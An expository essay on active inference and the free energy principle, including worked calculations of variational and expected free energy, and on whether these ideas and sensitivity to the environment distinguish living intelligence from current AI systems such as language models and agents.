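# Active Inference and Environmental Sensitivity as Differences Between Human and Machine Intelligence

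## The claim and the ideas behind it

Active inference is a theory in neuroscience about how living things perceive, learn and act. It holds that an organism uses a model of its world to predict what it will sense next. When a prediction fails, the organism can revise the model or act to make the prediction come true. It also acts simply to find things out. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory with colleagues from the 2000s onward. Since chatbots came into wide use, Friston and some other neuroscientists, biologists and philosophers have used the theory, or ideas close to it, to distinguish living intelligence from artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that AI lacks two features of living intelligence: people and animals act to test and fulfil their predictions, and they and their surroundings constantly influence each other.

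An infant, for example, shakes a rattle and hears a noise, stops and hears nothing, then shakes it again. What the infant learns depends on what it does. A large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, gets most of its knowledge from its training text. That text may include thousands of descriptions of rattles, all written by people who had shaken one, but nothing the network does at this stage changes which sentence it is given next.

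*Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast at length. One of its examples is an experiment with three-month-olds, who cannot yet grasp objects well or make sense of other people's purposeful reaching. Researchers gave the infants Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. After some practice, the infants recognised the same action when an experimenter in similar mittens performed it. So acting helps an infant to understand action. The experiment cannot settle whether a system could gain that understanding from enough recorded text instead.

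### Models, errors and updating

A generative model is a model of how hidden causes in the world produce the signals a system receives. The causes are hidden because an organism receives only light, sound and pressure from an object such as a rattle, not the object itself. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) describes two basic parts of a generative model. The prior gives the probability of each hidden state before new evidence arrives. The likelihood gives the probability of each possible signal given a particular hidden state. Models for planning often add a third part, which describes how the states change when the organism acts.

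Bayesian updating is the rule for revising the beliefs in such a model. Suppose the infant starts at even odds between two explanations: the shaking makes the noise, or the noise comes from somewhere else in the room. A noise should follow nine shakes in ten if the first is right, and one in ten if the second is. The rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of what happened under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. One shake followed by a noise raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%. The proposal is that nervous systems arrive at something close to this result, not that infants do the arithmetic.

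Prediction error is the difference between the predicted signal and the signal received. The theory weights each error by its precision, which reflects how reliable the signal is. For example, a mismatch seen clearly in good light should change the model more than one seen dimly at dusk.

An organism can reduce prediction error by changing the prediction, through perception and learning, or by changing the signal, through action. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, illustrate action with temperature control. In a thermostat, a sensor measures the room's temperature, a comparator finds the gap between the reading and the setting, and a heater closes the gap. One can read the setting as a prediction that the device makes true. In a mammal, temperature-sensitive neurons do the sensing, the hypothalamus makes the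 comparison, and shivering or sweating corrects the temperature. The animal can also walk into the shade. "Prediction" here is a technical term for the states to which a model gives high probability, and it doesn't imply a conscious forecast.

Some actions serve mainly to gain knowledge. In *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, Parr gives the example of turning one's head towards a sound to locate it. Di Paolo and colleagues call this epistemic action, to distinguish it from ordinary goal-directed action.

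The thermostat also corrects errors by acting, but few people would call it intelligent. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, point out that the mathematics of active inference can describe even a pair of swinging pendulums. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference from an adaptive kind, in which a system selects actions based on their expected consequences. Only the adaptive kind could plausibly separate a person from a chatbot, because mere active inference is common to people and pendulums.

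### How a language model learns, and when it becomes an agent

Language models also learn by prediction. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. Active-inference theorists call this quantity surprise. Back-propagation calculates how each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, contributed to the penalty, and the training program shifts each weight slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

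*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) directly likens an organism, which has to predict its sensations, to a language model, which predicts text. The model's predictions depend on the preceding text and the statistics of language, whereas the organism's depend on its own history and on the requirement that it keep sensing what living creatures of its kind sense. The organism then acts to make its predictions come true.

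Next-word prediction is only the first stage of training. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes the usual next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces answers, they are scored according to people's preferences, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more probable. Developers also score answers with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. In this second stage, the model's own output affects what it learns from, so the description of a machine that learns from recorded text fits the first stage better. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

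By itself, such a model turns text into more text. Developers turn it into what engineers call an agent by adding a harness, which is software that passes it observations, carries out the actions it outputs, and returns the results. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program will run it, read the error message, edit a file, and run it again. This is a closed loop because each action changes what the model receives next.

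Philosophers often use "agent" in a stronger sense. Kiverstein and colleagues see the unsolved problem as how to build artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but argues that those purposes currently come from outside. A coding agent is clearly an agent in the first sense but probably not in this stronger one. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "really acts" comes from switching between the two senses.

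### Where the idea comes from

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston trace the theory to several older ideas. In 1866 the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the mind works out what probably caused the ambiguous evidence it gets from the senses. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain holds a small-scale model of its environment and can use it to try out an action before taking it. In 1948 Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of a maze rather than just repeating the turns that brought food.

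The part of active inference that deals with action descends from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Wiener and his colleagues meant it to apply equally to animals and machines. A cybernetic system has a desired state, measures how far the current state is from it, and acts to reduce the difference. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that any good regulator must be a model of the thing it regulates.

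The emphasis on life has a different source. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as autopoietic, meaning they continually produce the conditions of their own existence. The psychologist James Gibson argued that animals see the world in terms of what they can do with it.

In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard gave the inference idea a form that neuroscientists could test. In their model of the visual cortex, higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send back only the errors. In 2005 Friston derived this scheme from a single quantity, variational free energy, which is a computable upper bound on surprise. Over the next five years he and his colleagues extended the approach from perception to action, and then to living things in general. Under the broadest version, the free energy principle, any system that persists apart from its surroundings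 can be described as minimising free energy. Parr acknowledges that critics object that such a general principle can't be falsified.

The theory's own developers drew up this lineage, and it looks neater than the history was. They concede that the traditions were somewhat disconnected from one another and that some people see Helmholtz's and Gibson's as conflicting.

Large language models changed how people saw Friston's ideas. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford and Google DeepMind, debated Friston before the British Neuroscience Association. The Agora Collective's *What is Fundamental Intelligence?* reports Summerfield's remark that Friston had spent twenty years arguing that the brain is a generative model, and that for nineteen of them everybody found this eccentric. The models supported half of Friston's view by showing how much a network can learn from prediction alone,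 but they cast doubt on the other half because they learned this without a body and, at first, almost without acting. Friston and several allies answered in *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the limits of "passive AI", and much of the present argument follows from it.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Some defenders of the claim apply it only to today's systems. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) list features of animal learning that they find largely missing from current AI, including exploration for its own sake and action from the start. They also think AI reverses the order in which animals learn. A child handles cups before learning the word "fragile", whereas the robot models they discuss mostly begin with language and then attach sight and movement to it. They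 leave open whether the biological features are essential or incidental, and allow that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of a domain such as space. Shea also limits his claim to the present with the word "(yet)", because he thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own and sees tiny hints of this already.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat intelligence as something that many kinds of material can support. They offer engineers five design principles from biology, which suggests they think some machines could follow them. Summerfield took a similar position in the debate, arguing that current systems lack bodies, active information-seeking and richer memory, and that engineers should add them.

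Prakash and Friston (2026) make a firmer version of the claim in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, where they write that systems like Claude and ChatGPT will never do what the brain does. They immediately restrict this to AI based on language models, and later say that curious AI is possible in principle if developers replace reinforcement learning with active inference. Their piece is a magazine essay and reports no experiment. Both writers have commercial ties to AI. Friston is chief scientist at Stanhope AI, and Prakash is chief of staff at New Sapience, which is building a deterministic kind of AI. The essay gives too little support for a "never" from people with a rival approach, although their commercial ties don't make them wrong.

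Johannes Jaeger, of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, makes the strongest claim. The subtitle of his *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) says that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be. He argues that natural agency needs a circular organisation across several levels, and that the algorithms of current AI are too flat for this, whatever their size. The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, which introduces an interview from July 2026, extends the claim beyond current methods. It says that living beings must regenerate themselves and judge what matters for staying alive, and that AI "does not and cannot".

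Seth (2026) makes a related claim about consciousness in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, but grants that current AI is arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways. A reader can share all his doubts about machine experience and still reject the claim about intelligence.

### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the strongest version of the argument needs four premises:

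1. Human and animal intelligence works by active inference and tight coupling to the environment.
2. Current AI systems lack both.
3. The lack belongs to machines as such, and not only to today's designs.
4. Intelligence requires both.

The first two claims establish only a difference between humans and machines. Adding the fourth implies that current AI is not intelligent. All four are needed to conclude that no machine can be intelligent.

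Each premise needs its own evidence. The first is a question for biology and psychology, and it could turn out to be false without any change in what machines can do. It could also be true without supporting the fourth, because the way animals solve a problem may not be the only way. The second depends on systems that change from month to month, and it may be true of a chatbot but false of an agent running in a loop. The only logical link is between the second and third premises. If a single existing machine had both features, the second would be false of that machine and the third would be false outright. But the third could also be false while the second was true, if today's AI lacked both features entirely and some later design had them.

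The third premise also needs support from outside the theory. Active inference is mathematical, and Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulated agent that used it to learn chemotaxis, the way bacteria move towards food. So anyone who claims that machines can never have what organisms have must point to something beyond active inference, as Jaeger does with self-regeneration.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Poth and colleagues understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control driven by minimising uncertainty in changing environments, which makes the premise true almost by definition. They contrast this with the definition given by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a machine that achieved goals across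 such a range without active inference would refute the premise.

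## How active inference works

Active inference uses variational free energy to measure how well an agent's beliefs account for a signal it has already received, and expected free energy to measure how promising a plan is before the agent carries it out. Both can be calculated by hand in a small example.

Food is in one of two boxes, left or right, with probability 0.5 each. An arrow on the wall points to the correct box nine times in ten. The agent, which could be an animal or a robot, can open only one box, but it can look at the arrow first.

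### Free energy and surprise

Suppose the agent looks and the arrow points left. Its model gives a probability of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) to the food being on the left and the arrow pointing left, and 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5) to the food being on the right and the arrow pointing left. These add up to 0.5, the total probability of seeing the arrow point left. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of this total, which is 0.693 nats. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

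Adding two numbers is easy, but realistic models have far too many possible states. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, points out that a model with just 80 unknown quantities, each with ten possible values, would need a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms. An agent therefore needs something it can compute from the beliefs it already has. Variational free energy, F, meets this need:

F = E_Q[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

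Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state, in this case the location of the food. P(o, s) is the probability the model gives to the two together, Q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state, and E_Q is an average weighted by that belief. A little algebra turns the formula into:

F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The first term is surprise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so free energy can never be lower than surprise. Free energy equals surprise only when the agent's belief is the correct Bayesian answer. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) proves the same bound in a different way. The bound is useful because an agent can improve its beliefs by lowering free energy without calculating surprise.

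If the agent ignores the arrow and keeps its belief at 50–50, its free energy is 1.204 nats. If it moves to the correct belief, 90% for the left box, free energy falls to 0.693 nats, which equals the surprise. If it overreacts and moves to 99% for the left box, free energy is higher, at 0.764 nats.

Free energy also splits into complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and inaccuracy, which is how badly the belief fits the observation. The unchanged belief has no complexity and an inaccuracy of 1.204. The correct belief has a complexity of 0.368 and an inaccuracy of 0.325. So the agent accepts some complexity in return for a much better fit. The 0.368 reappears with the opposite sign in the score for plans, and this change of sign is the subject of a long dispute about the theory.

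The name "free energy" comes from physics, where it is also an energy minus an entropy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) cautions that the two are different quantities. Variational free energy uses the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the outside world, so a low value does not indicate how much metabolic energy a brain uses.

### Changing beliefs or changing the world

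An agent can lower free energy in the same two ways it reduces prediction error. It can change its beliefs or, as *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes, seek out the parts of the world that fit them. In the example, changing beliefs removes the 0.511 nats of excess but doesn't change the surprise, because the arrow has already appeared. Only action can change what the agent senses next.

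Active inference treats an agent's preferences as prior beliefs about outcomes. For the agent's actions to bring it food, its model must give finding food a high probability. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 to finding food and 0.2 to finding none, then finding food has a surprise of 0.223 nats and finding none has a surprise of 1.609 nats. Without such preferences, an agent could keep its surprise low by staying in a dark, silent room.

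Patrick Kenny explains in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* how predictions could produce movement. On this account, the brain predicts the bodily sensations an action would cause, and reflexes contract muscles or release hormones until the sensations match the prediction. To reach for a box, for example, the brain would predict the feeling of an outstretched arm.

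Treating preferences as beliefs risks wishful thinking. An agent that expects food with probability 0.8 shouldn't conclude that the box in front of it has an 80% chance of holding some. Millidge and colleagues deal with this by giving the agent an accurate model for perceiving and predicting, and a copy biased towards the outcomes it wants.

### Scoring a plan

An agent can't compute the free energy of a signal that it hasn't received, but it can predict which signals a plan might bring and average over them. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, give the usual formula for expected free energy, G, which in its simplest form is:

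G(plan) = E[−ln P(o | preferences)] − E[D(Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan))]

The first term is the average surprise of the plan's outcomes, measured against the agent's preferences. It is low when the plan will probably lead to something the agent wants. The second term is information gain, which is how much the agent expects the plan's observations to change its beliefs. Information gain is subtracted, so it lowers the total, and a lower total is better.

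Looking at the arrow reduces the agent's uncertainty about the food from 0.693 nats to 0.325, whichever way the arrow points, so the information gain is 0.368 nats. The gain would be the full 0.693 nats if the arrow were always correct, and zero if it were correct half the time.

Theorists often split expected free energy into risk, the gap between predicted and preferred results, and ambiguity, how vague the observations are expected to be. Some base risk on hidden states and others on outcomes, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns that the two versions are not automatically interchangeable. Two researchers who both say that an agent "minimises expected free energy" may therefore have given it somewhat different goals.

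The agent can also learn about more than the current state. Friston and colleagues distinguish states, parameters and structure. In the example, the state is where the food is today, a parameter is how reliable the arrow is, and structure includes whether the arrow has anything to do with food. An agent unsure of the arrow's reliability would have a reason to check it against the boxes over many trials. Their 2025 simulations deal with structure. The simulated agent can see the colour of each of three balls only by looking at it, and it must discover the rule that makes a choice correct. It chooses the observations that best distinguish between the rules that are still possible. However, it starts with a working model of the game that lacks only this rule.

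Once it has scored the plans, the agent usually picks one at random, with better plans more likely to be chosen. A setting called precision controls how strongly the agent favours the best plan.

### Looking before opening

The table scores the plans in the two-box example, using the preferences given earlier. It leaves out the arrow's appearance because the agent has no preference about which way the arrow points. In the last two rows, someone has permanently locked both boxes.

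| Plan | Chance of food | Expected surprise, judged by preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box at once | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| Look, then open the box the arrow points to | 0.9 | 0.362 | 0.693 | −0.331 |
| Boxes locked: don't look | 0 | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| Boxes locked: look | 0 | 1.609 | 0.368 | 1.241 |

While the boxes can be opened, looking first has the better score. At a precision of 1 the agent would look first about 64% of the time, and at a precision of 10 almost always. The difference in score comes entirely from the better chance of food, not from curiosity, because both plans have a total information gain of 0.693 nats. Opening a box also shows where the food was, so the agent learns this under either plan. The plan that starts with a look gains 0.368 nats from the arrow and the remaining 0.325 from the box.

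An ideal reward maximiser, which chooses the plan with the highest average reward, makes the same choice. If food is worth one point, then opening a box without looking at the arrow earns 0.5 points on average, and looking first earns 0.9. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.4 points to see the arrow. So an agent can seek information without valuing it for its own sake.

This reasoning requires the agent to plan what it will do after each possible observation. Standard active inference instead compares fixed sequences of actions, such as "look, then open the left box", which finds food only half the time. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, while a recursive version, sophisticated inference, is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps. Both proofs assume that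 the agent knows how its actions change the world, draws exact inferences, and has an arbitrarily strong preference for reward.

In the standard scheme, the information term partly compensates for this short-sightedness. The agent looks because looking is informative, then replans with its updated beliefs. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) finds more generally that expected free energy approximates the best reward-seeking policy by valuing information.

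The two kinds of agent behave differently once the boxes are locked. Looking can no longer affect whether the agent eats, so the reward maximiser is indifferent to looking and wouldn't do it if it took any effort. The active inference agent still looks, because doing so lowers its expected free energy by 0.368 nats. It would even accept a slightly worse outcome in order to look, as long as the loss was less than 0.368 nats by its own preferences. A second look at the same arrow would provide no information, so the agent wouldn't look again.

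### Rewards, preferences and predicted words

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximize reward, a score that comes from outside the agent and that an engineer has usually designed. Active inference replaces this score with preferences inside the agent's model. De Vries argues that this avoids a separate reward-design stage and that an agent can learn its preferences from experience.

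Replacing rewards with preferences is a smaller change than it sounds, because an engineer can convert any reward into a preference by making an outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In most of de Vries's discussion, the practitioner specifies the agent's preferences along with the rest of its model. A designer who assigns food a probability of 0.8 supplies a goal from outside, just as one who awards a point for food does. The contrast between preferences and external rewards is more convincing for animals, whose preferences come from evolution and the needs of their bodies.

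Reinforcement learning can also produce curious behaviour. A pure reward maximiser ignores the arrow over the locked boxes, but developers have long added bonuses for information gain, as Millidge and colleagues note. De Vries likewise accepts that reinforcement learning can represent uncertainty and support exploration. He objects that engineers usually add these abilities as extra parts, whereas in active inference they come with the objective. This is an argument about elegance and perhaps reliability, and he concedes that the engineering case for active inference is still "largely unvalidated".

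Friston and colleagues make the stronger claim that ordinary learning schemes assign values to states of the world, while active inference assigns them to beliefs about those states. Looking at the arrow changes the agent's beliefs but doesn't move the food, so a scheme that values only the food's location can't assign any value to looking. They add that an agent "cannot learn to be curious", because the information it would gain depends on its current beliefs, which change as it learns.

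The first part of this is true of simple reinforcement learning, but not of a reward maximiser that tracks its own beliefs, which is why the ideal one in the example looks first. The second part is doubtful. An agent's beliefs depend on where it started and what it has observed since, so a system that receives its whole history as input could learn a fixed rule for when to explore, even though the same action is informative on one occasion and useless on another.

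Next-word prediction differs from both. A language model trained on thousands of written records of the two-box task, each stating where the arrow pointed and where the food was, would learn to give a probability of 0.9 to the box the arrow indicated. Its average penalty on the word naming the box with the food would settle at 0.325 nats, which is the uncertainty that remains once the arrow is known. In records where nobody had looked at the arrow, the penalty would stay at 0.693 nats. This kind of training does not reward the model for finding out more.

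The model also doesn't need a bound on surprise, because it directly computes the probability of each possible next word. Kenny suggests that organisms can't work the same way because sensory signals are so noisy that useful predictions are possible only at the level of their hidden causes. So a brain and a language model can both reduce surprise while facing rather different problems.

### The principle and the theory of brains

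The free energy principle is much broader than this account of planning. De Vries sets out three assumptions behind it. First, the system and its surroundings change under regular forces and random noise. Second, together they keep to a steady long-run pattern in which some conditions are far more probable than others. Third, a boundary called the Markov blanket separates the inside of the system from the outside. It follows that the system's internal and active states tend to move towards the more probable conditions or, equivalently, to reduce surprise.

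This result involves beliefs only if a theorist interprets the system's internal states as encoding probabilities about the outside world, and de Vries acknowledges that the dynamics don't require this interpretation. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* makes a similar point about the mathematics. Minimised free energy equals surprise by definition, so calculating one from the other doesn't show that the system contains a model, updates beliefs or minimises anything.

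As a theory of brains, active inference also includes claims that experiments could count against, about what neurons compute, how predictions move muscles, and when people will seek information. The locked boxes provide a simple test. If people and animals consistently ignored free information that they couldn't use, this would be evidence against the theory's account of planning. It wouldn't be evidence against the free energy principle, which doesn't depend on any particular formula for choosing actions. Kenny therefore treats the two as separate, and a person can accept active inference as a description of animals without accepting the principle as a law about everything that persists.

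### Whether curiosity follows from minimising free energy

Friston and his colleagues have usually presented expected free energy as a consequence of the free energy principle, which would mean that curiosity needs no separate explanation. They argue that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and should therefore choose the plans that will minimise it in the future. Because the future is uncertain, the agent has to use an expected value.

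Millidge and colleagues showed in 2020 that the argument has a gap. They took the formula for variational free energy, made it depend on a plan, and averaged it over the observations that the plan might bring. They call the result the free energy of the future. Like the original, it is an upper bound on surprise, but it includes information gain with a plus sign, so information gain counts against a plan. In the two-box example, the information gain is the complexity of 0.368 nats, which measures how far the arrow moves the agent's beliefs. An agent interpreting a signal it already has should change its beliefs no more than the evidence requires, but an agent that applied the same rule to planning would try to get its food while learning as little as possible.

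Getting from there to the standard formula requires subtracting the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy includes curiosity by construction. They don't dispute that the formula is useful, but they propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. This keeps the same information term and becomes variational free energy once the observation has arrived.

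Kenny objects to two approximations behind the standard formula. One assumes that an observation, such as the arrow in the example, won't change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The other assumes that the agent's model matches its predicted beliefs combined with its preferences. If both were true, observations and hidden states would be independent, and the information gain term that the derivation is supposed to justify would be zero.

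In Kenny's alternative to expected free energy, the agent minimises a single divergence between its predictions and its model of the world, using methods already standard in machine learning. For perception, this is the same as minimising variational free energy. For action, it tends to favour informative plans but doesn't guarantee them. The algorithm also improves its score at every step, which Kenny says no version of expected free energy can guarantee.

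De Vries and colleagues had already proposed a way to repair the link in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025). They add prior beliefs to the agent's model. One favours plans that keep many future states open, and another favours states in which observations are informative. With these priors, the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a complexity term, so planning becomes ordinary free energy minimisation. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) tested the method and found that agents using it still handled uncertainty better than agents that only try to match their preferences.

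This shows that the two free energies are compatible, but the curiosity now comes from the added priors, so the question that Millidge and colleagues raised becomes why an agent should have those priors. De Vries offers an explanation based on scale. A large agent made of many small ones averages out its internal noise, so the remaining uncertainty is about the world, and the agent can reduce it by investigating. This explanation depends on several conditions about how the parts interact, and whether real brains meet them is an open question.

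*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning with expected free energy amounts to variational inference on the agent's predictive model plus two kinds of correction. One makes the agent seek information, and the other turns inference about what will happen into a choice of what to do. In three simulated grid worlds, agents with both corrections outperformed agents that lacked either.

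Minimising free energy is therefore not enough to make an agent curious. Its model or objective needs something more, which animals may have acquired through evolution and engineers can build into machines. This weakens the idea that living things are curious as a matter of physics. The claim that people and animals behave as active inference predicts is unaffected, because it rests on observation.

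### Exploring without seeking information

Like active inference, the maximum occupancy principle describes agents that explore without an external reward. According to this principle, agents act to keep as many future paths of action open as possible. Such an agent has no preferred outcomes and places no value on information, but it still avoids starving because death would close off all its future paths.

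*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares the two in a simulated world of 25 squares with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and each meal restored 15. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. The active inference agent's only preference was to avoid running out of energy.

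Active inference agents mostly settled beside one source, while occupancy agents travelled between the two. For the closest comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a precision at which both agents acted about equally randomly and lived about equally long. The occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. Raising the precision made the active inference agent live longer but roam less. It covered less of the grid than the occupancy agent at every setting.

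Staying put was a reasonable response to this world. The corner where the agent stayed offered both food and clear observations, and because a source could fill or empty at any step, even one the agent had just checked was worth checking again. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in richer environments, where many things are uncertain at once.

A rat that wanders between two feeding sites might be gathering information or keeping its options open. To support active inference in particular, an experiment has to show that animals go where they have the most to learn and stop going there once they have learned it.

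## What it means to be sensitive to the environment

The other half of the claim about living intelligence is that people and animals are sensitive to their surroundings in a way that AI is not. This can mean at least four things. A smoke alarm is sensitive in the weakest sense, because it responds to an input. A cook responds to what matters in context, so she ignores steam from a pan but not smoke from the oven. She is also coupled to the pan, in that she turns down the heat, watches what happens and adjusts it again. Finally, she can adapt what she knows about ovens in general to a friend's oven that runs hot.

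Any machine with an input is sensitive in the smoke alarm's sense, so the claim needs one of the stronger meanings.

### Responding to what matters

Kiverstein and colleagues begin with an old difficulty in AI. Suppose a robot has a detailed model of kitchens. Anything in the model might bear on what the robot should do next, and the situation keeps changing, but the robot has to find the few facts that matter without searching through everything it knows. They call this the problem of meaning, and they use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably. Correlation isn't enough for meaning, since the state of a smoke alarm correlates with smoke even though the smoke means nothing to the alarm.

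Kiverstein and colleagues argue that an organism's needs determine what is relevant to it. A living thing has to keep producing itself or break down, a kind of organisation they call autonomy. Autonomy makes some things good for the organism and others bad, whatever an observer thinks. An organism also needs adaptivity, which is the ability to detect that it is approaching a dangerous limit and change course before reaching it. For example, a hungry animal looks for food before its energy runs out. The animal's needs shape what it perceives, so it doesn't first perceive a neutral world and then work out what is relevant.

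Habits could also be a source of relevance, alongside survival. Smoking and drinking morning coffee, for example, sustain themselves through repetition and fade without it, even if they do the body no good. Engineers find it very hard to build a robot that produces its own body, but they might manage to build one that acquires habits. The robot would then evaluate situations by whether they helped it keep those habits going.

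Kiverstein and colleagues think active inference could describe such a robot mathematically, but they admit that nobody has yet built the formal models. Most active inference models avoid the problem of meaning because their designers specify the possible actions in advance. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues also object to the mathematics, arguing that a system which keeps returning to the same set of states does not retain its history, whereas an organism's history changes what it can do. Miguel Aguilera and his colleagues studied simple linear systems and found that the free energy principle applied only where agent and environment influenced each other symmetrically. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the models are idealisations, and that a real system can break their assumptions for a time while meeting them on average. That may be true, but they also say that history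 and asymmetry make something an agent, so the idealisation leaves out what matters most to their argument.

"Relevance" also covers both picking out what bears on a task and having something at stake in it, and a system can have one of these abilities without the other. Language models now do the first well, at least with text. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain how the attention mechanism in these models calculates how much each word in a passage matters to the others, so that a verb can be matched with a subject many words earlier. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did this in 96 different ways at each of 96 successive stages. In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Kiverstein and colleagues wrote that the problem of meaning was still unsolved. Since then, training on text has gone a long way towards solving the part of that problem that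 involves picking out what is relevant, without giving the model any needs.

### Getting a grip

Bruineberg and Rietveld (2014), in *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances*, describe relevance as it appears to someone who is already acting. They start from Gibson's affordances, the possibilities for action that the environment offers. A solicitation is an affordance that stands out as relevant to a particular animal at a particular moment. A carrot solicits eating from a hungry rabbit. Once the rabbit has eaten it, the burrow may solicit sleep, but if something rustles in the bushes, the same burrow solicits hiding.

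Grip is how well placed someone is to deal with the situation. Bruineberg and Rietveld take the idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that every picture in a gallery has a best viewing distance. Visitors drift towards that distance without deciding to. In the same way, people who step into a crowded lift space themselves out. *Cultural Affordances* gives the example of boxers, who tend to move to the distance from a punching bag that suits their strikes. In each case, the person feels that something is slightly off and moves to correct it.

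Bruineberg and Rietveld connect environmental sensitivity to active inference by treating free energy as a measure of how poorly an organism's internal activity is attuned to its surroundings. This attunement happens on several timescales at once. For example, the opening bars of the music determine whether a couple will dance a tango or a waltz, and each dancer then adjusts every step in response to small cues from their partner.

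The account is limited to people who already have the relevant skill and are in a familiar kind of situation. It therefore better explains how an experienced waiter moves through a busy restaurant than how a new one copes on the first evening.

### Fitting general knowledge to a new case

*The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* (Linson, Clark and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a first visit to a university campus. A visitor who has seen other universities can predict that this one will have lecture halls and probably a café, but not where they are. By wandering around, reading signs and asking people, the visitor turns a vague model of campuses into a detailed model of this campus.

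Poth and colleagues consider this ability central to intelligence. They argue that an intelligent organism has to make accurate predictions and carry them over from one context to another. To be accurate, a prediction should be both right on average and specific. "There is food somewhere in this park" may be true but is too vague to act on, while "there is food under that bench" is specific but may be false.

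Abstraction helps an animal see what two situations have in common, but it removes details that the animal needs in order to act. Poth and colleagues call putting these details back "re-concretisation". For example, New Caledonian crows in experiments have bent wire into a hook to get food they couldn't reach when no ready-made hook was available. They had to turn the general idea that a tool can bring hidden food within reach into a specific bend in the wire they had. Similarly, a ballet dancer learning salsa has to adapt what they know about balance and timing, using feedback from their body and their partner to correct their first attempts.

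Poth and colleagues think current AI is poor at being sensitive to its environment, for two reasons. Training averages over so many cases that detail gets lost, and the trained system then produces an output for each input and stops, so it gets no feedback that could fill in the detail. Their evidence for the first reason is fairly weak. They cite AlexNet, an image classifier that seemed to recognise animals but had really learned to detect blurred backgrounds. However, AlexNet dates from 2012 and learned only from labelled still photographs. They also take the fact that many language models now consist of specialised parts as a sign that one general network loses detail, but developers use this design largely because it saves computation. The second reason applies to a chatbot that answers and stops, but not to an agent that tries something and reads the result. Experiments can measure whether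 such agents can adapt general knowledge to a new place.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), a philosopher of biology, argues that prediction and perception serve action, rather than the other way around. In his view, acting effectively sometimes means reducing uncertainty, but it can also mean embracing it, and the resulting sensory feedback is sometimes fairly unimportant. If he is right, a test of environmental sensitivity should examine what a system does and what effects its actions have, and shouldn't require it to predict its sensations well.

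### Four tests

The stronger meanings suggest four questions to ask about any system, living or not:

- Feedback: does the system see the results of its actions?
- Inquiry: does it seek information?
- Lasting change: does experience change it lastingly?
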